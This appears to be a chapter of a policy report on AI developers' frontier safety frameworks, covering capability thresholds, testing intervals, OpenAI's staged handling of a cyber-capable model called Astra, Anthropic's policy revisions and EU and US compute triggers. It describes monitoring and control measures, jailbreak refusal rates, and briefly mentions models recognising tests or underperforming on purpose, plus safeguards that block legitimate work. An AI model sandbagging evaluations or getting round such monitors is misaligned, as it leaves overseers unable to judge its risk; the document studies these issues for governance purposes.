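Twelve AI companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for detecting and containing their models' most dangerous abilities. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, as mentioned earlier, High covers help for beginners and Critical covers help for experts. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

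A threshold sets out in advance what a company should do, but someone still has to notice when a model crosses it, so developers combine thresholds with several other tools.

| Tool | What it assumes | If an ability appears between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Developers can name the danger in advance and test for it | Fails until the next test |
| Retesting after a set growth in compute or time | Little changes within one interval | Fails until the next test |
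| Safety margin below the threshold | Developers can measure how far away the threshold is | Fails if the jump is larger than the margin |
| Precautionary classification | Developers know which abilities to doubt | Works only if they already had doubts |
| Staged release | Early users reveal problems before access widens | Limits how many people can misuse the ability |
| Monitoring after release | Monitors recognise misuse in time to stop it | May catch it, if it resembles known misuse |

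### Intervals and margins

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute takes better algorithms into account, so a model has four times as much if it performs like an older model trained with four times the computation. Anthropic planned to track it as a weighted average over data from relevant fields, such as coding and science, but an average can rise smoothly while one ability jumps.

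A fourfold interval between assessments is longer than the lead Snell and colleagues had on three of four tasks when they fine-tuned small models to predict where an ability would appear. Six months between assessments is also long enough for a score to rise from 0.5% to 79% on the hypothetical ARC-AGI-3 curve described earlier, where the odds of success triple every month.

A safety margin is meant to cover the interval between evaluations. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If a model was a factor of six below a threshold, its successor could use four times as much effective compute and still be a factor of 1.5 below. But in its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict a margin with its techniques. It thought the risk was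 minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that an emergent ability would break. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024.

A better harness can also bring out an ability between tests, so OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound.

Staged release and monitoring still offer some protection after a model shows an unexpected capability, but monitoring has to work quickly. OpenAI tracks only dangers whose harm would be immediate or irreversible, so its monitoring has to detect attempts to cause harm before they succeed. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot monitor every copy or withdraw them.

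### GPT-6 Astra, by date

OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity in 2025 and 2026 is a good example of using capability thresholds under uncertainty, although it doesn't involve vision. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of practically important flaws. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

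In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold but wrote in the system card that it expected models to reach that threshold soon. It also began planning as though each new model could reach it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, however, called it the first model that "hits" High, Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards were the same whether or not the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills.

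On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

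On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The reasons included the Hugging Face break-in as well as Astra's test results, so the threshold alone did not cause the delay. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

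On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, 25 days after first raising the possibility. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that Astra could break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of a well-defended operating system.

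This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few, so the designation still required judgement. A perfect score on ExploitBench could not have removed the need for judgement, because such a score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a restricted version. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed to refuse about one attempt in 12, so OpenAI added classifiers and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from these safeguards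 could slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before it was certain, as precautionary classification is meant to do. But it did not predict the ability, which OpenAI discovered by testing a model it had already built. Any work on Astra before 7 August took place under weaker controls, and later testing would have extended that period.

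The case also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. The April 2025 version, the most recent, called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still describing the revision as future work. It paused the activities that fell short of its new controls and continued others. This may have been a sensible response to a model that was only possibly Critical, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

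### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Similarly, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the structure.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main assessment | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis when a significantly more capable model comes out |
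| If Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | Apply the stronger safeguards | Publish the evidence and its reasoning about the remaining risk |
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Use interim measures, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Commit to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |

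In one of these situations, Anthropic has a clear lead, and it would delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk or no longer believed it had the lead. In the other, every competitor with a comparable model can already make such an argument, and Anthropic would delay until it could too. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A surprising jump in biology or hacking ability would therefore not trigger a promised delay by itself. Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, whatever its competitors do.

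Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on all developers. If the careful ones stop and the others continue, the least careful set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every other developer can make it too, and companies that each wait for the rest may never slow down. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives the change qualified support, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

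The old rule was also becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As models approach a threshold, a rule that treats it as crossed unless the company can show otherwise applies to nearly every release. The company must then either accept the stronger safeguards permanently or rely on judgement calls to avoid them.

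In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, which is weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July and still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Google's earlier warning level

Google has tried to reduce the risk of discovering a capability too late by adding a lower threshold. Its policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, is built on Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches the critical one. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said it applied some safeguards before models reached critical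 levels.

A tracked level below the critical one helps if an ability grows slowly enough for a test to detect it between the two levels. If a model passes both levels between one test and the next, Google gets both warnings at once.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages in November. It first gave access to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Fairwind, and planned to improve the safeguards before opening the model to developers in general (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Government testers may find problems that a developer missed, but a voluntary process covers only the companies that agree to it.

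Early users can also be unrepresentative. Defenders are likely to discover what Carbon can do to find and fix flaws, but they have little reason to try fraud and may never upload a photograph of a laboratory culture. A staged release that starts with one profession is therefore a good test only of the abilities that profession uses.

### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared the twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

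| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not how well the commitment works or whether the company keeps it. They involve subjective judgement, and low scores are not surprising in a field this young. They also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google's. The 54% figure is more useful than the median because it shows that companies could promise much more without inventing anything.

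Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the most important result for unpredictable abilities. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. Retesting more often doesn't solve this, because a test for hacking will not reveal a new ability to identify people from their walk. Open-ended searches by outside experts might reveal such an ability.

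Stelling's group also found that many companies use phrases such as "may consider" for actions like pausing development, which lets them set a condition for acting without committing to act on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight companies with conditions for halting development and nine that address how often to test.

Some of these rules cover new kinds of input. OpenAI's framework applies to significant new features of an existing model if they might plausibly take the model past a threshold that earlier safety reports don't address. Adding image input to a text model could therefore require new tests, but OpenAI decides whether the change is large enough.

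### Compute as a legal trigger

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a trigger, so its rules can apply before anyone finds a particular ability in a model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. By the approximation C = 6ND, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass this threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

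A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The Act's criteria for designation include benchmark results, the number of users and the kinds of input and output the model handles. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could begin fining developers a year later.

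Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Its chapter on safety asks for several things that bear directly on unpredictable abilities:

- Estimates of when the developer expects a model to exceed the highest level of risk that its models have reached so far, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. A range of dates or a probability distribution is acceptable.
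- Lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, which the developer can define by time or training compute, for example.
- A safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that work less well than expected.

The code doesn't set the size of the margin. That is reasonable, because Anthropic could not reliably measure its own sixfold margin, but regulators must then decide whether a developer's margin is large enough. The forecasts may be more useful in the long run. If developers record them before training, regulators can compare them with the results and learn whose forecasts to trust.

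American states have taken a related approach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

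Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised on the model it released, and whether the records support its conclusions. This would help with the problem in the Astra case, where OpenAI judged its own compliance. But if a framework only provides that the developer "may consider" a pause, even an excellent auditor will find no violation when the developer continues. An auditor also cannot discover an ability by confirming that the developer followed a test plan that overlooked it.

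The case for using compute as a trigger is mainly practical. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so the duty can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. A model can't lower the figure by recognising a test or doing badly on purpose. Ruan and colleagues found that compute also tracks general ability reasonably well within a model family. A compute threshold also spares small developers the cost of rules meant for the largest models.

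The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that capability doesn't depend on training compute alone. Some model families use compute far more efficiently than others, distillation from a stronger model can make a small training run more capable, and the count leaves out what tools and longer reasoning add after training. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year, while it still covers older, weaker ones that used more compute. Outsiders also find it hard to apply. For instance, Chen and colleagues' estimate for Kimi K2.5 is too rough to place the model above or below it.

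These objections rule out compute as a measure of danger, but they are much weaker against using it to decide which developers must run tests. A compute threshold used this way only has to catch most of the models worth testing, and regulators can add the exceptions by name. They would also need to revise the threshold as training becomes more efficient. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs may turn out to be harmless, but a developer large enough to train it can afford the evaluations needed to find out.
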